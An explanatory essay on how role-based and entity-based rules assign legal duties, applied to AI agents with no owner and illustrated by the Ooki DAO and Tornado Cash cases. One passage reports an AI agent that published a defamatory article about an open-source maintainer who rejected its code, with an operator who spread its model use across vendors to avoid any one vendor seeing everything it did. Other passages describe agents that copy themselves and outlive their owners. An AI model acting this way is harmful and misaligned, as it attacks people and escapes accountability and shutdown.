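# Role-based versus entity-based regulation of AI agents that have no owner

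## How the two approaches assign duties, and what it means for an agent to have no owner

Role-based and entity-based regulation are two ways of deciding who must comply with a rule. Role-based regulation places a duty on whoever performs a function. Speed limits, for example, apply to everyone who drives on the road. Writers on finance usually call such rules "activity-based" or "function-based". Entity-based regulation places a duty on an organisation because of what it is, which may mean its registration, licence or size. In many countries, for example, a company above a certain size must have its accounts independently audited, whatever its business.

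Under either approach, a rule needs a duty-bearer, the person or organisation that the law holds responsible for compliance. A speed limit needs a driver, for example, and an audit requirement needs a company. The duty-bearer is usually easy to find, but this becomes hard when a service runs on an autonomous AI agent (software that pursues a goal with little human supervision) that nobody owns or can switch off.

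Few regimes are purely role-based or purely entity-based. Usually, anyone who performs a regulated function must register or get a licence, and registration then brings further duties. A business that wants to take deposits from the public must first get a banking licence; once it has one, it must keep a minimum of capital and open its books to inspectors. The line between activities that need a regulator's authorisation and those that do not is called the regulatory perimeter. *Regulating big techs in finance* (Carstens, Claessens and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules for financial services as requiring providers to hold licences for specific lines of business.

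If a service starts operating and nobody applies for the licence, the trigger is still met, because it depends only on what the service does. But the duties that follow registration never begin, because there is no licence-holder to owe them. That leaves the prohibition on performing the function without a licence, which is useful only against someone who can stop performing it.

### The debate in financial regulation

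Much of the vocabulary comes from an argument that followed the financial crisis of 2008. Regulators had long assumed that danger to the whole financial system came from banks, until AIG, an insurer, and the investment banks Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers got into trouble that spread to other firms. *Regulating Entities and Activities* (Kress, McCoy and Schwarcz, 2019) traces the US response. Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of top financial regulators, and gave it two tools. The council could designate an individual non-bank firm as systemically important, which placed the firm under extra supervision by the Federal Reserve. It could also single out a risky activity, whichever firms engaged in it, and recommend that the responsible agencies regulate it, though they were free to ignore the recommendation.

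The council designated four firms (AIG, Prudential Financial, General Electric Capital and MetLife) and used its power over activities once, in 2012, on money market funds. Official opinion then shifted towards regulating activities, a position the Treasury took in a 2017 report, and by 2019 none of the four designations was still in force. Kress and colleagues regard the shift as a serious mistake. They argue that a firm's riskiness depends on how its activities and risk management interact, so a regulator who examines one activity at a time can find each harmless and miss the danger in the combination. They still want activity-based rules alongside the designations, partly because such rules make it harder to escape regulation by moving a business into a different kind of firm.

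Staff at the International Monetary Fund (2014) drew the problem as a grid, with types of activity on one side and types of entity on the other. If rules cover only one type of entity, such as banks, lending can move to another type of firm and escape them. Rules that cover lending itself would still apply there, but they would not cover a different, unregulated activity that the lenders took up.

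*Entity-based vs activity-based regulation* (Borio, Claessens and Tarashev, 2022), a paper by economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, argues that imprecise terms have marred the debate and muddled slogans such as "same activity, same risk, same regulation". It distinguishes the two kinds of rule by what they constrain. An activity-based rule constrains one activity taken alone, and the rule-maker sets its strictness by looking only at that activity. Operating standards for payment services are an example, provided they ignore the rest of the provider's business. An entity-based rule constrains a combination of activities within one entity. Minimum capital requirements for banks are the standard example, because they tie how a bank funds itself to the riskiness of its lending.

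Borio and colleagues favour activity-based rules where an activity can break down even though the firms performing it are sound, and where a rule can deal with that activity in isolation. They favour entity-based rules where a firm's failure would bring the activity down with it. Banking mostly fits the second case. Heavy borrowing and the use of short-term funding for long-term loans are features of an entire balance sheet, so entity-based rules are central to financial stability policy. The two kinds of rules can also reinforce each other.

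Their discussion of large technology firms that have moved into payments is the most relevant to AI agents. They write that activity-based rules are the natural starting point, so that these firms face the same requirements as everyone else in payments. They doubt that this is enough, because the failure of one such firm could disrupt many services at once. They suggest that the firms may have to put their financial business into designated legal entities that supervisors can oversee. *Fintech regulation* (2021), another BIS paper, also finds a strong case for relying more on entity-based rules.

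These arguments concern financial stability and do not settle how to regulate, for example, bad advice to a single customer. The BIS test, which is based on how regulators calibrate a rule, does not determine who owes the duty either. But both camps assumed that there was a firm to constrain. Even an activity-based rule, as Borio and colleagues define it, constrains entities in their performance of the activity.

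### Two meanings of "role"

In writing on AI, "role" often means a position in making or using an AI system, which differs from its meaning in finance. A provider develops the system, or has someone develop it, and supplies it under its own name, and a deployer uses the system under its own authority. The European Union's AI Act assigns many of its duties by such supply-chain roles. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) uses "role" in a sense closer to this one when it discusses making "role-based duties" work across AI supply chains. Singapore's guidance on AI agents is also closer to this meaning. Its 2026 update separates the responsibilities of platform providers from those of system providers and app developers, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026).

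"Role" can mean a position in the AI supply chain or a function someone performs, and a party can have one without the other. A firm that puts a chatbot on its website is a deployer whether the chatbot suggests recipes or recommends shares, but of the two, financial law regulates only share recommendations. A human stockbroker who uses no AI performs the regulated function but has no supply-chain role. Role-based regulation, in the sense that applies to speed limits or investment advice, concerns the function.

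### What an AI agent is, and who normally stands behind it

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) defines AI agents as systems that pursue complex goals on their own, with little human oversight. The AI Act does not define "agent", but agents fall under it because they meet its general definition of an AI system (*AI Agents Under EU Law*, 2026). According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a human user sets the goal, and the agent works out the means, changes them as new information comes in, and can call on other AI systems and software tools. It also acts directly, for example by placing an order or making a payment, whereas an ordinary chatbot only produces text.

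An agent normally involves several parties. According to Reed and colleagues, a developer trains the underlying model, one or more deployers adapt it for a particular purpose, and a user puts it to use. (The AI Act calls this user the "deployer".) A recipient is affected by the result but has no part in producing it. Knowledge is divided among these parties. Developers know the model's weaknesses but not what people will do with it, while users know what they want from it but may never learn of the weaknesses.

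Regulators ordinarily assume that the responsible party understands the risks of its activity and can control them. Reed and colleagues think autonomous AI undermines this assumption even when every party is present and identifiable. They would keep the regulated user primarily responsible and bring developers and deployers within regulation for the risks they shape. Singapore's government takes a similar position. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), an announcement from the digital ministry (MDDI), stresses that humans are ultimately accountable and addresses its advice to the organisations that deploy agents. Both approaches depend on there still being a user or organisation to hold responsible.

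### How an agent comes to have no owner

An ownerless agent is an AI agent that keeps operating although no identifiable person owns it, directs it or can stop it. The simplest cause is neglect. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, imagines a newsletter whose software gathers articles from the web, emails them to subscribers, collects the fees and pays its own bills. If the record of who owned it were lost, the newsletter would keep appearing. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes a similar problem in offices, where an agent stores its instruction but not the purpose behind it, and keeps running after the person who gave the instruction has moved on. In a 2026 survey cited there, 82 per cent of organisations had discovered unapproved agents in operation, and only a fifth had a procedure for retiring old ones. A vendor of control tools commissioned the survey, so the figures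 are rough. Most of those agents are also far from ownerless, because they run inside an organisation that can find them and shut them down.

Fagan draws a similar line. He argues that an agent of unknown origin on a firm's private server should belong to the firm under the old property doctrine of accession, by which a calf belongs to the owner of the cow. If the agent has copied itself to rented cloud servers, its connection to the firm is weaker, and he would give it to whoever first gains control of it, as the law does with wild animals. The economist Tyler Cowen raises the case of an agent that creates another without any human telling it to, and thinks nobody owns the offspring. Fagan answers that the parent's owner should own the offspring as long as someone can trace it to its origin, and that ownership becomes difficult to assign when nobody can.

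An agent can also lose its owner when the owner dies. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that earns enough to pay its server costs and causes harm years after its owner has died. The possibility of an agent outlasting its owner is clearest on blockchains, which are ledgers that thousands of independent computers maintain together. A smart contract is a program that is stored on a blockchain and runs automatically when someone calls it. If it is immutable, nobody can change it, including the person who wrote it.

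The owner of such an agent can be a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group that governs shared software or funds by token votes and often has no registered legal form. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) lists three ways a blockchain agent can lose its owner: a person dies, a person loses the cryptographic key that gives access, or a DAO's members stop taking part. The blockchain does not record the change, and payments continue from the agent's wallet. If the money runs out, the agent freezes until anyone sends it more.

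Their paper is design fiction about an imaginary technical standard dated 2035, and it describes a mechanism but no real cases. The mechanism also has a practical limit. An immutable contract can survive without anyone's help, but an agent also needs a language model. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues note in *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) that many of the most capable agents rent theirs from a commercial vendor, which records each request against an account. Such an agent lasts only as long as the vendor keeps serving it. The harder case is the kind of system defined in *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), which acquires its own money and computing power and needs no continuing human participation.

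Finally, an owner may exist but stay hidden. Leibo and colleagues draw a comparison with merchant ships, whose owners can hide behind shell companies in a country that will not cooperate with foreign courts. Hiding the owner of an AI agent can take much less effort. In February 2026 an agent using the name MJ Rathbun published an article attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python library Matplotlib, after he had rejected its code. Days later, Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* reported that the agent was still active and that nobody had claimed it. The operator then came forward anonymously. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, he had run the agent on an isolated virtual machine and rotated between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it was doing.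 He left it running for six days after the article appeared.

Chocron and colleagues explain why such cases are hard to trace. The victim sees what the agent does but cannot tell which account is behind it, while the model vendor has the account records but does not know which of its many sessions did the harm. Investigators have matched the two in individual incidents, but each case takes a separate investigation across several organisations. A hidden owner can therefore often be found, and can then switch the agent off. If the owner has died, even an heir cannot switch it off without the key.

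### Five questions to ask of any rule

Another of Fagan's examples, an automated tax preparation service whose ownership has become obscure, helps show what a rule needs to work against such an agent.

1. What triggers the duty? A rule for anyone who prepares returns for customers covers the service from its first customer. A rule for registered tax firms does not, until somebody registers.
2. Who bears it? Legislators may name the duty-bearer directly, or courts may apply a control test, which finds the duty-bearer by asking who can change, stop or profit from the service. The programmer, the last known owner and the people who receive the fees are all candidates, and they may be different people.
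3. Can a court or regulator reach them? Leibo and colleagues use the word "addressability" for this: it must be possible to identify someone, communicate with them and make them bear consequences. A cryptocurrency wallet has an address in the technical sense and may still lead to nobody.
4. Can they comply? The author of an immutable smart contract may be easy to find and quite unable to alter it. Punishing that person might deter other programmers, but the returns would go on being prepared as before.
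5. What remedy works? A fine needs assets to collect from, and an order to stop needs somebody able to obey it. Where both are missing, the law may have to act through a choke point, a third party on which the agent depends, such as its cloud host, its model supplier or its payment service. Maritime law offers another model, which Leibo and colleagues would adapt to AI agents: a court can seize the ship itself and sell it to pay the judgment, even if the owner never appears.

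## The Ooki DAO case: suing an organisation that had never registered

In *CFTC v. Ooki DAO* (2022), the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which supervises trading in futures and similar contracts, sued a DAO that had no registration, address or officers. The DAO ran a trading service that its founders had handed over to largely anonymous token holders, and nobody came to court to defend it. The case involved no AI agent, only smart contracts that followed fixed rules, but the court had to decide who owed the duties of a trading firm after the firm had given the business away.

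### The trading software and its transfer

Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner founded bZeroX, a Delaware company that launched a set of smart contracts called the bZx Protocol in 2019. Customers used it to bet, with borrowed money, on the price of one cryptocurrency against another. According to the CFTC's *Order Instituting Proceedings Pursuant to Section 6(c) and (d)*, a trader who expected ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, to rise against DAI, a token whose value tracks the dollar, would deposit some ether as collateral. The smart contract then borrowed DAI from a pool funded by other users, swapped it for more ether on a separate exchange, and locked that ether up. The trader received a token representing the position, which might gain five times as much as ether itself. If ether fell instead, the contract kept enough of the collateral to cover the loss.

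The company still had a great deal of control. Bean and Kistner alone held its "administrator keys", which let them change the code, pause trading, block withdrawals and move the funds in the contracts. They used the keys several times to halt trading after thefts. They also ran a website that let customers open a position with a few clicks and advertised that no proof of identity was required. By the company's account, it collected about $550,000 in fees.

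On 23 August 2021 the company transferred the software and its keys to a DAO. Kistner told users on a public call that when regulators asked the founders to comply, "we have nothing we can really do", because everything would belong to the community.

After the transfer, any token holder could propose a change. Holders discussed it on an online forum, usually took a non-binding "snapshot" poll, and then held a binding vote on the blockchain. They approved a budget Bean and Kistner had proposed, voted to compensate members who had lost money in a theft, and in December 2021 renamed the organisation Ooki DAO. Customers kept trading as before, and their fees went into a treasury the DAO controlled.

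### The settlement and the lawsuit of September 2022

On 22 September 2022 the CFTC (2022) announced that it had settled with the company and its founders and, on the same day, sued the DAO in federal court in California. It made the same three charges in each case:

1. Leveraged commodity trades with the general public must take place on an exchange that the CFTC has approved, and these did not. The CFTC treats cryptocurrencies as commodities.
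2. Anyone who solicits or accepts orders for such trades, and takes customers' money to back them, is acting as a futures commission merchant (a type of broker) and must register. Neither the company nor the DAO had done so.
3. Futures commission merchants must check their customers' identities, under rules against money laundering. The company and the DAO made no checks.

These duties are role-based, since each depends on what the service does. The third also qualifies the previous section's point that the duties which follow registration never begin if nobody registers, because the CFTC applies the identity-check rule to anyone who acts as a futures commission merchant, registered or not. A regulator that writes its detailed rules this way can charge an unregistered operator with breaking them as well as with operating without a licence.

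The founders and the company, without admitting or denying the findings, agreed to pay $250,000, stop breaking the rules, leave the DAO and help the CFTC with its lawsuit. The CFTC held the founders liable on two grounds. Until August 2021 they had controlled the company, and the Commodity Exchange Act makes controllers liable if they knowingly induce a violation or fail to act in good faith. For the period after the transfer, the CFTC relied on their membership of the DAO. It classed the DAO as an unincorporated association run for profit, counted everyone who had voted their tokens as a member, and held that members of such an association are personally liable for its debts, like partners in a firm.

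CFTC Commissioner Summer Mersinger objected to the second ground in her *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger Regarding Enforcement Actions* (2022). She accepted that an association can break the law, but argued that the Act makes one person responsible for another's violation only as the principal of an agent, an aider and abettor, or a controller, and not merely as a member. To support liability based on membership, the CFTC had cited two contract disputes and a slip-and-fall claim, all private lawsuits under state law.

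She also thought the rule would have perverse effects. A token holder who voted on a proposal unrelated to commodities law would become liable for all the DAO's violations, while one who abstained would not. This would discourage token holders from voting, even for a proposal to obey the law.

Mersinger would have charged the founders with aiding and abetting, because they set up the DAO to continue a business they knew well and then kept promoting it. Her approach has the advantage of punishing people for what they did. It would work against someone who deliberately releases an unlawful service and walks away, but not against an owner who lost track of a piece of software, because aiding and abetting requires knowledge of the wrongdoing and an intention to assist it.

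### How the token holders became a "person"

The Commodity Exchange Act imposes liability on "any person" who breaks it, and defines a person to include individuals, associations, partnerships, corporations and trusts. The list does not mention software, so the CFTC had to show that the DAO was one of the listed entities. It argued that the DAO was an association.

Four groups that were not parties to the case filed amicus curiae briefs opposing the CFTC: the investment firms Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz, and two advocates for decentralised finance, LeXpunK and the DeFi Education Fund. Some of them argued that a DAO is a technology, so suing one is like suing the internet.

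Judge William Orrick disagreed. According to The Block's *CFTC and crypto lawyers duke it out over service in Ooki DAO case* (2022), he told a hearing on 7 December that the CFTC appeared to be suing "an entity, not a technology". He explained why two weeks later in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* (2022). The CFTC could have sued bZeroX for the way it used its keys to run the software. The token holders now had the same keys and voted on how to use them, so the CFTC could sue the group they formed. Orrick limited this conclusion to the facts of the case, and it would be hard to extend to software that has no keys.

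The next step was to show that the DAO had the legal capacity to be sued. For unincorporated groups, federal courts look first to the law of the state where the court sits. California allows people to sue an unincorporated association under the name it uses, and defines such an association as a group of two or more persons joined by mutual consent for a common lawful purpose. California courts also ask whether the group uses a common name and whether fairness requires them to recognise it as a legal entity.

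The amici argued that strangers who cast different votes at different times had not consented to anything together. Orrick replied that the question was whether people had consented to join, and that anyone who did not want a say in running the DAO could sell their tokens. The amici also cited California cases holding that street gangs are not associations because their purpose is unlawful. Orrick answered that the DAO's purpose was to govern trading software, which is lawful if the operator follows the rules. On fairness, he wrote that the service was violating federal law by operating without registration, and that "someone must be responsible".

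The judge added that even if a group fails the state's test, federal procedure allows a suit against it in its common name to enforce federal law. The federal definition of an association does not require a lawful purpose, so an organisation could not avoid such a suit by arguing that its own business was illegal.

Orrick also took a wider view of membership than the CFTC, which counted only token holders who had voted. He thought those who had not voted seemed to be members too, since the purpose of holding a token was to be able to vote. That would remove the unequal treatment Mersinger complained of, but only by counting the people who abstained as members.

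### Serving a lawsuit through a chat box

A US court cannot proceed against a defendant until the plaintiff has formally delivered the legal papers, a step called service. An association's papers normally go to an officer or an appointed agent, but Ooki DAO had neither, nor any postal address. The CFTC instead sent the papers through the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted a notice on the site's public discussion forum. Soon afterwards, someone acknowledged the lawsuit on the forum. Orrick (2022) approved this form of service on 3 October.

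The amici asked the judge to reconsider. The DeFi Education Fund argued that the CFTC had not shown, as it was required to, that its method of service was likely to reach the voting token holders described in its complaint. Others said the agency should have served individual holders, or sued them as unnamed defendants and then used the court's powers to identify them. Some amici also suspected that the CFTC had designed the case to end in a default, so that no defendant would contest its theory.

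At the December hearing, Orrick learned from the CFTC's lawyers that Bean and Kistner were token holders living in the United States. In his *Order to Serve Individuals or Show Cause* (2022), he told the agency to deliver the papers to the two men as well, to give the DAO the best practicable notice. But the settlement had barred the founders from any part in the DAO, and their lawyer accepted the papers on their behalf only as individuals, so the only members the CFTC could identify and serve had no power to respond for the group.

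Orrick then upheld the service. The method of service must be reasonably calculated to give actual notice, a standard that also satisfies the constitutional right to due process. He relied on a 2002 appeal decision that allowed service by email on a company that had chosen to be reachable only by email. Ooki DAO had likewise chosen its chat box and forum as the ways to reach it. Holders discussed proposals on the forum before they voted, so a notice there would reach at least some of them, and the CFTC did not have to reach them all. Orrick also had evidence that the notice had worked, because the DAO's Twitter account had discussed the case and its members had held a snapshot vote on how to respond. He wrote that if the DAO did not appear, that would be a "strategic decision".

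This reasoning depends on people reading the messages. If an AI customer-service agent answered the chat box and nobody read its logs, a court might find it much harder to conclude that any person had received notice.

### A judgment without a defence

Nobody appeared for the DAO, and on 8 June 2023 Orrick ruled against it in the same court's *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023). When a defendant defaults, a US court generally accepts the plaintiff's properly stated allegations about liability as true, and on that basis he found all three violations. He also held that the DAO was an "association" under the Commodity Exchange Act itself, a question he had left open in December.

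Orrick imposed a penalty of $643,542, or $214,514 for each violation. He also permanently enjoined further violations and ordered the DAO's website removed. The amici had opposed removing the website, but he thought it "may be the only way of ensuring the permanent injunction has any effect".

Smart contracts stay on a blockchain after a website is removed, and anyone who knows a contract's address can call it directly or build another website that does so. The token holders could have paused trading by voting to use their keys, but the judgment does not establish that they ever did, or that trading stopped. It is also unclear who would pay the penalty. In his December order, Orrick had doubted whether the CFTC could make individual token holders pay sums that it sought from the DAO's treasury. His doubt is in tension with the agency's position in the settlement that members are personally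 liable.

The judgment has limited weight as a precedent. It comes from a trial court, so it does not bind other judges, and nobody tested the facts. Orrick declined to adopt the detailed findings of fact that the CFTC had drafted for him, but he relied partly on the earlier settlement, saying the founders had admitted in it to running the platform unlawfully. In fact they had settled without admitting or denying the findings, though they had agreed that the CFTC could treat those findings as true in its later cases.

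The legal arguments were tested more thoroughly, because the four amici had able lawyers and Orrick answered them at length. The decision's weakest point is probably its finding that the token holders operated the software, the one factual matter the amici disputed. They said that voting on governance was different from taking customers' orders. Orrick pointed to the token holders' control of the keys. A DAO whose members could vote only on minor settings would have a stronger defence, but someone would have to appear in court to make it.

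### Private lawsuits against token holders

Users of the software had already sued on a different theory, arguing that the DAO was a general partnership. In November 2021 a hacker emailed a bZx developer a malicious attachment, stole his private key and took about $55 million of users' cryptocurrency. The DAO approved a compensation plan, but the victims alleged that full repayment would take thousands of years. Nineteen victims, who had lost $1.7 million in total, sued for negligence. If the DAO was a general partnership, every partner would be personally liable for the whole loss.

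California law treats two or more people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners as partners, whether or not they intend to be. In the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California's *Order Denying in Part and Granting in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2023), Judge Larry Burns found that the victims had plausibly described such a partnership, because token holders could vote on how to run the business and could vote to pay themselves out of the treasury. The defendants replied that the token holders' powers were narrow, that nobody had agreed to share losses, and that the theory would make every holder liable without limit. Burns answered that a partner need not control the whole business, and that an agreement to share profits normally implies sharing losses too. He also noted that the founders had chosen not to register the DAO in a form that would have limited its members'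 liability.

Burns was deciding whether the case could go ahead, so he had to assume that the victims' account was true. He allowed the claims against Kistner and two investment firms to continue. He dismissed those against Bean and two of the founders' companies, but the victims could file them again.

A second case concerned Lido DAO, which runs a service for staking (locking up cryptocurrency to earn rewards). Andrew Samuels, who bought its tokens on an exchange, sued the DAO and several venture capital firms that had invested in it. In *Andrew Samuels v. Lido DAO*, Judge Chhabria (2024) was also ruling on motions to dismiss. According to The Defiant's *California Rules Governance Participants Are Liable for Lido DAO's Actions*, he wrote that Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz had allegedly taken part in Lido's governance, so it was plausible that they had "jointly carried on the DAO's business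 for profit". Both firms had also filed briefs in the Ooki case. *Is A DAO A General Partnership, Unincorporated Association, Or Nothing At All?* explains that Chhabria also cited the Ooki ruling as a fallback in case Lido was not a partnership.

The court had not found the investors liable, although the headline in The Defiant suggests that it had. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, on Eric Goldman's blog, cautions that the claim "may still fall apart". It adds that anyone who buys a token from an earlier holder might take on potentially limitless liability for what the DAO had already done. The obvious remedy is to give the DAO a legal form that protects its members, but a California bill to create a special form for non-profit DAOs failed.

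Later rulings have dealt with procedure. In September 2025 the court in the Lido case held that defendants had waited too long to ask for private arbitration and so had lost any right to it, according to Duane Morris' *Key Crypto Class Action Trends* (2025). A federal appeals court reached the same conclusion in October in *Houghton v. Polychain Alchemy*, another case about DAO tokens. Both decisions kept the claims in court without deciding whether token holders are partners.

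The partnership theory is much harsher on token holders than the CFTC's case against the DAO, because it puts a partner's own savings at risk, whereas a judgment against an association may reach only its common funds. Plaintiffs therefore have a reason to look for wealthy token holders, who in turn have a reason to insist on a registered company. Neither theory applies to an AI agent that runs alone, because an association and a partnership each need at least two people and such an agent has no members.

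### The five questions applied to Ooki DAO

1. The trigger was the service itself: offering leveraged commodity trades to the public. The DAO owed the duties from the day it took over, although it had never registered.
2. The duty-bearer was the group of token holders, as an association. The CFTC also held the founders personally liable, and private plaintiffs want to hold individual token holders liable as partners.
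3. The CFTC reached the group through its own forum, because members still read it. It could name only the two founders as individual members.
4. The members could have complied. They held the keys, and a vote could have paused trading or changed the code.
5. The settlement worked best, because it bound two known people. Against the DAO, the most practical order was the removal of the website, since a hosting company could carry that out without the members' help. The penalty and the injunction relied on people who had already chosen to stay away from court.

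## The Tornado Cash cases: software that nobody can change

Judge Orrick could treat Ooki DAO as a defendant because its token holders had keys to the trading software. By contrast, the developers of Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency has come from, permanently gave up their power to change its central programs in 2020, and since then nobody has been able to alter those programs or switch them off. To stop criminals from using the service, the US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list in 2022, much as it would list a foreign company, and federal prosecutors charged two of the developers as individuals in 2023. An appeals court ruled against the sanctions. One of the developers, Roman Storm, has so far been convicted on one of three counts.

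### What the service did, and who could change it

Every payment on the Ethereum blockchain is public, so anyone who connects an address with a person can read that person's payment history. Mixers such as Tornado Cash hide that connection. As Judge Don Willett describes in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), a user deposited a fixed amount, such as 100 ether, in a smart contract called a pool and received a password. The user later presented the password and withdrew the same amount to a different address. If only one person had used the pool, an observer could easily match the two payments, but with thousands of identical deposits, the observer could not tell which withdrawal matched which deposit.

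People had lawful reasons to use Tornado Cash. Tyler Almeida, a plaintiff in *Van Loon*, used it to donate to the Ukrainian war effort because he feared that Russian hackers would trace the gift back to him. Thieves used it too, including the Lazarus Group, hackers who steal cryptocurrency for North Korea.

The developers first kept the ability to update the pools. They gave it up in a public procedure with more than 1,100 participants, which made at least twenty smart contracts immutable, including the pools. People could still change the parts around them:

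- The website, tornado.cash, let ordinary users reach the pools without technical knowledge. Whoever ran it could alter it or take it down.
- Relayers were third parties who dealt with a practical problem. A new address has no ether to pay the network's fee, and sending it some would reveal who owned it. The relayer paid the fee and took it, plus a commission, out of the withdrawal, without ever having custody of the user's money. The developers kept a register of relayers in a smart contract that could still be changed.
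- A DAO, whose members held a token called TORN, could vote on new projects and optional features. It had no power over the pools. Members who locked up their tokens in order to vote received a share of most relayers' fees.

Users did not need any of these parts, since anyone with enough skill could send instructions straight to a pool. The legal disputes were largely about whether to judge the service by the pools or by the parts around them.

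### The sanctions listing

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block "any property" in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps the list of sanctioned parties. This is entity-based regulation because the restrictions depend on who is listed, but the main duty falls on everyone else under US jurisdiction, who must stop dealing with the listed party. A listing can therefore work without that party's cooperation, which makes it attractive against a service that has no management.

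On 8 August 2022 OFAC added Tornado Cash's website, 37 smart contracts and a donation address to its sanctions list. Three months later it replaced this listing with one that covered 53 Ethereum addresses and described Tornado Cash as an entity organised through its DAO. OFAC alleged that North Korea's Lazarus Group had laundered money through the software, but not that North Korea owned or controlled it.

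To comply with the sanctions, GitHub immediately took down the source code it hosted, and Circle, which issues a digital dollar called USDC, froze the coins at the listed addresses. But the pools kept working. As Willett observed, even the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money. Law-abiding people risked breaking the sanctions without doing anything, because a stranger could send them ether from a pool and nobody can refuse a transfer on Ethereum.

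Six users sued the Treasury. The trial court ruled for the Treasury in 2023, but the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit reversed in November 2024. Judge Willett, writing for a three-judge panel, asked what "property" meant when Congress passed the Act, and concluded from dictionaries and Supreme Court cases that property must be capable of being owned. Owners can use a thing, dispose of it and exclude others from it, but nobody could exclude others from the pools.

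The Treasury pointed out that its regulations count "contracts of any nature" and "services of any nature" as property. The trial court had deferred to those regulations, but the Supreme Court had since told judges to interpret statutes for themselves. Willett thought the pools did not meet the Treasury's definition anyway.

Willett first rejected the idea that a smart contract is a legal contract. The trial court had compared the pools to a vending machine, which makes a standing offer to anyone with a coin. Willett answered that a vending machine has an owner who can restock it, unplug it or take it away. A contract needs at least two parties, and a user of the pools had no other party to contract with.

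He also held that the pools were not services. The dictionary he relied on defined a service as a form of human effort, and he found that the pools involved none. They were tools that did nothing until a user made a deposit or entered a password.

The Treasury's remaining argument was that Tornado Cash profited from the pools, as an inventor profits from a patent. Willett replied that the fees came from the register of relayers, which could be changed, and that the Treasury had not shown that any foreigner received them. He added that a profit might show an "interest" in property, which the Act also requires, but could not turn something into property.

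Willett acknowledged that his reading had "real-world downsides" and left it to Congress to update the law. One downside is that developers have an incentive to give up control irrevocably, which puts their software out of reach of this power, rather than keep enough control to stop a thief. The ruling was otherwise narrow. Willett accepted that people can own smart contracts they are able to change, and took no position on whether Tornado Cash was an "entity".

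On 21 March 2025, the Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its list entirely, though it could have tried to keep the website and the register of relayers on it. Its explanation, quoted in Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision*, referred to "novel legal and policy issues" and did not concede that the listing had been unlawful. According to Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change*, the Treasury then argued that the lawsuit had become pointless, and the users replied that it was trying to escape a judgment. The trial court sided with the users that April and barred the Treasury from enforcing the listing. The appeals court never had to decide whether a DAO like this one is an entity that the government can sanction.

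DeFi Education Fund's *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash* notes that the Treasury did not remove Roman Semenov, a Russian developer of the service, from the sanctions list. The Treasury had sanctioned him in 2023. Semenov can own property, such as a bank account or a house, so Willett's reasoning about the pools does not help him.

### When software counts as a money transmitter

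Prosecutors focused on the function Tornado Cash performed. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) defines a money transmitter as a person who accepts money, or a substitute for it, from one person and transmits it to another person or place by any means. Anyone who does this as a business must register, check for money laundering and report suspicious transactions. These duties are role-based, so they apply to large companies and individuals alike.

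In May 2019 FinCEN published guidance on how the definition applies to cryptocurrency, including mixers. Someone who accepts a customer's cryptocurrency and passes it on in a way that hides its source is a money transmitter. Someone who only supplies the software is not, because FinCEN regards selling a tool as trade rather than money transmission. For wallets that need more than one person's approval to make a payment, FinCEN also considered whether the company had "total independent control" over the customer's money.

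The same guidance covered programs that run on a blockchain without a central administrator. FinCEN compared them to cryptocurrency cash machines and wrote that if such a program transmits money, the definition of a money transmitter applies to the program, its owners or operators, or both. Developers do not become money transmitters merely by writing the program, but they do if they use it to run a money transmission business. The position is clear when somebody owns or operates the program. If nobody does, the definition can apply only to the program, which cannot register or report suspicious transactions.

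Tornado Cash was neither clearly software nor clearly a service. The pools looked like a tool, because users kept their own passwords and nobody else could move the money, but the website and the relayers looked more like a service. The Treasury still sees a gap in the law and has asked Congress to define by role which participants in decentralised finance owe anti-money-laundering duties, according to Live Bitcoin News' *Treasury Backs Crypto Mixer Privacy in 2026 Report*.

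### The prosecution of Roman Storm

Federal prosecutors in New York indicted Storm and Semenov in August 2023. The Dutch authorities had already arrested a third developer, Alexey Pertsev. Storm, who lives in the United States, was the only one of the three to stand trial there, on three counts:

1. Conspiracy to launder money.
2. Conspiracy to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business.
3. Conspiracy to violate US sanctions, by helping the Lazarus Group to move stolen funds.

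Storm's lawyers relied heavily on the argument that he could not have transmitted anyone's money because he never held it and could not have moved it. Prosecutors answered that the criminal statute has its own, broader definition of money transmitting, which covers transferring funds for the public "by any and all means". In September 2024 Judge Katherine Polk Failla refused to dismiss the charges and held that the statute does not require control over the money. Under her reading, a person can commit the crime without meeting a test that FinCEN uses to decide who must register.

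In April 2025, before Storm's trial, the Justice Department told its prosecutors to stop charging cryptocurrency businesses with regulatory offences they had not committed wilfully. Storm's prosecutors then dropped the allegation that Tornado Cash should have registered. They kept the money transmitting charge under another part of the statute, which makes it a crime to run a business that transmits money the defendant knows comes from crime. The charge therefore depended on what Storm knew, and the jury did not decide whether he had failed in a money transmitter's ordinary duties.

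The trial began in July 2025. According to the DeFi Education Fund, which supports the defence, prosecutors argued that Storm knowingly operated a service that let criminals launder large sums. Their evidence concerned what he and his partners did around the pools: they ran and promoted the website, set up the system of relayers, and held TORN tokens that could rise in value with heavier use. In August the jury convicted him on the money transmitting count, which carries up to five years in prison, and could not agree on the other two.

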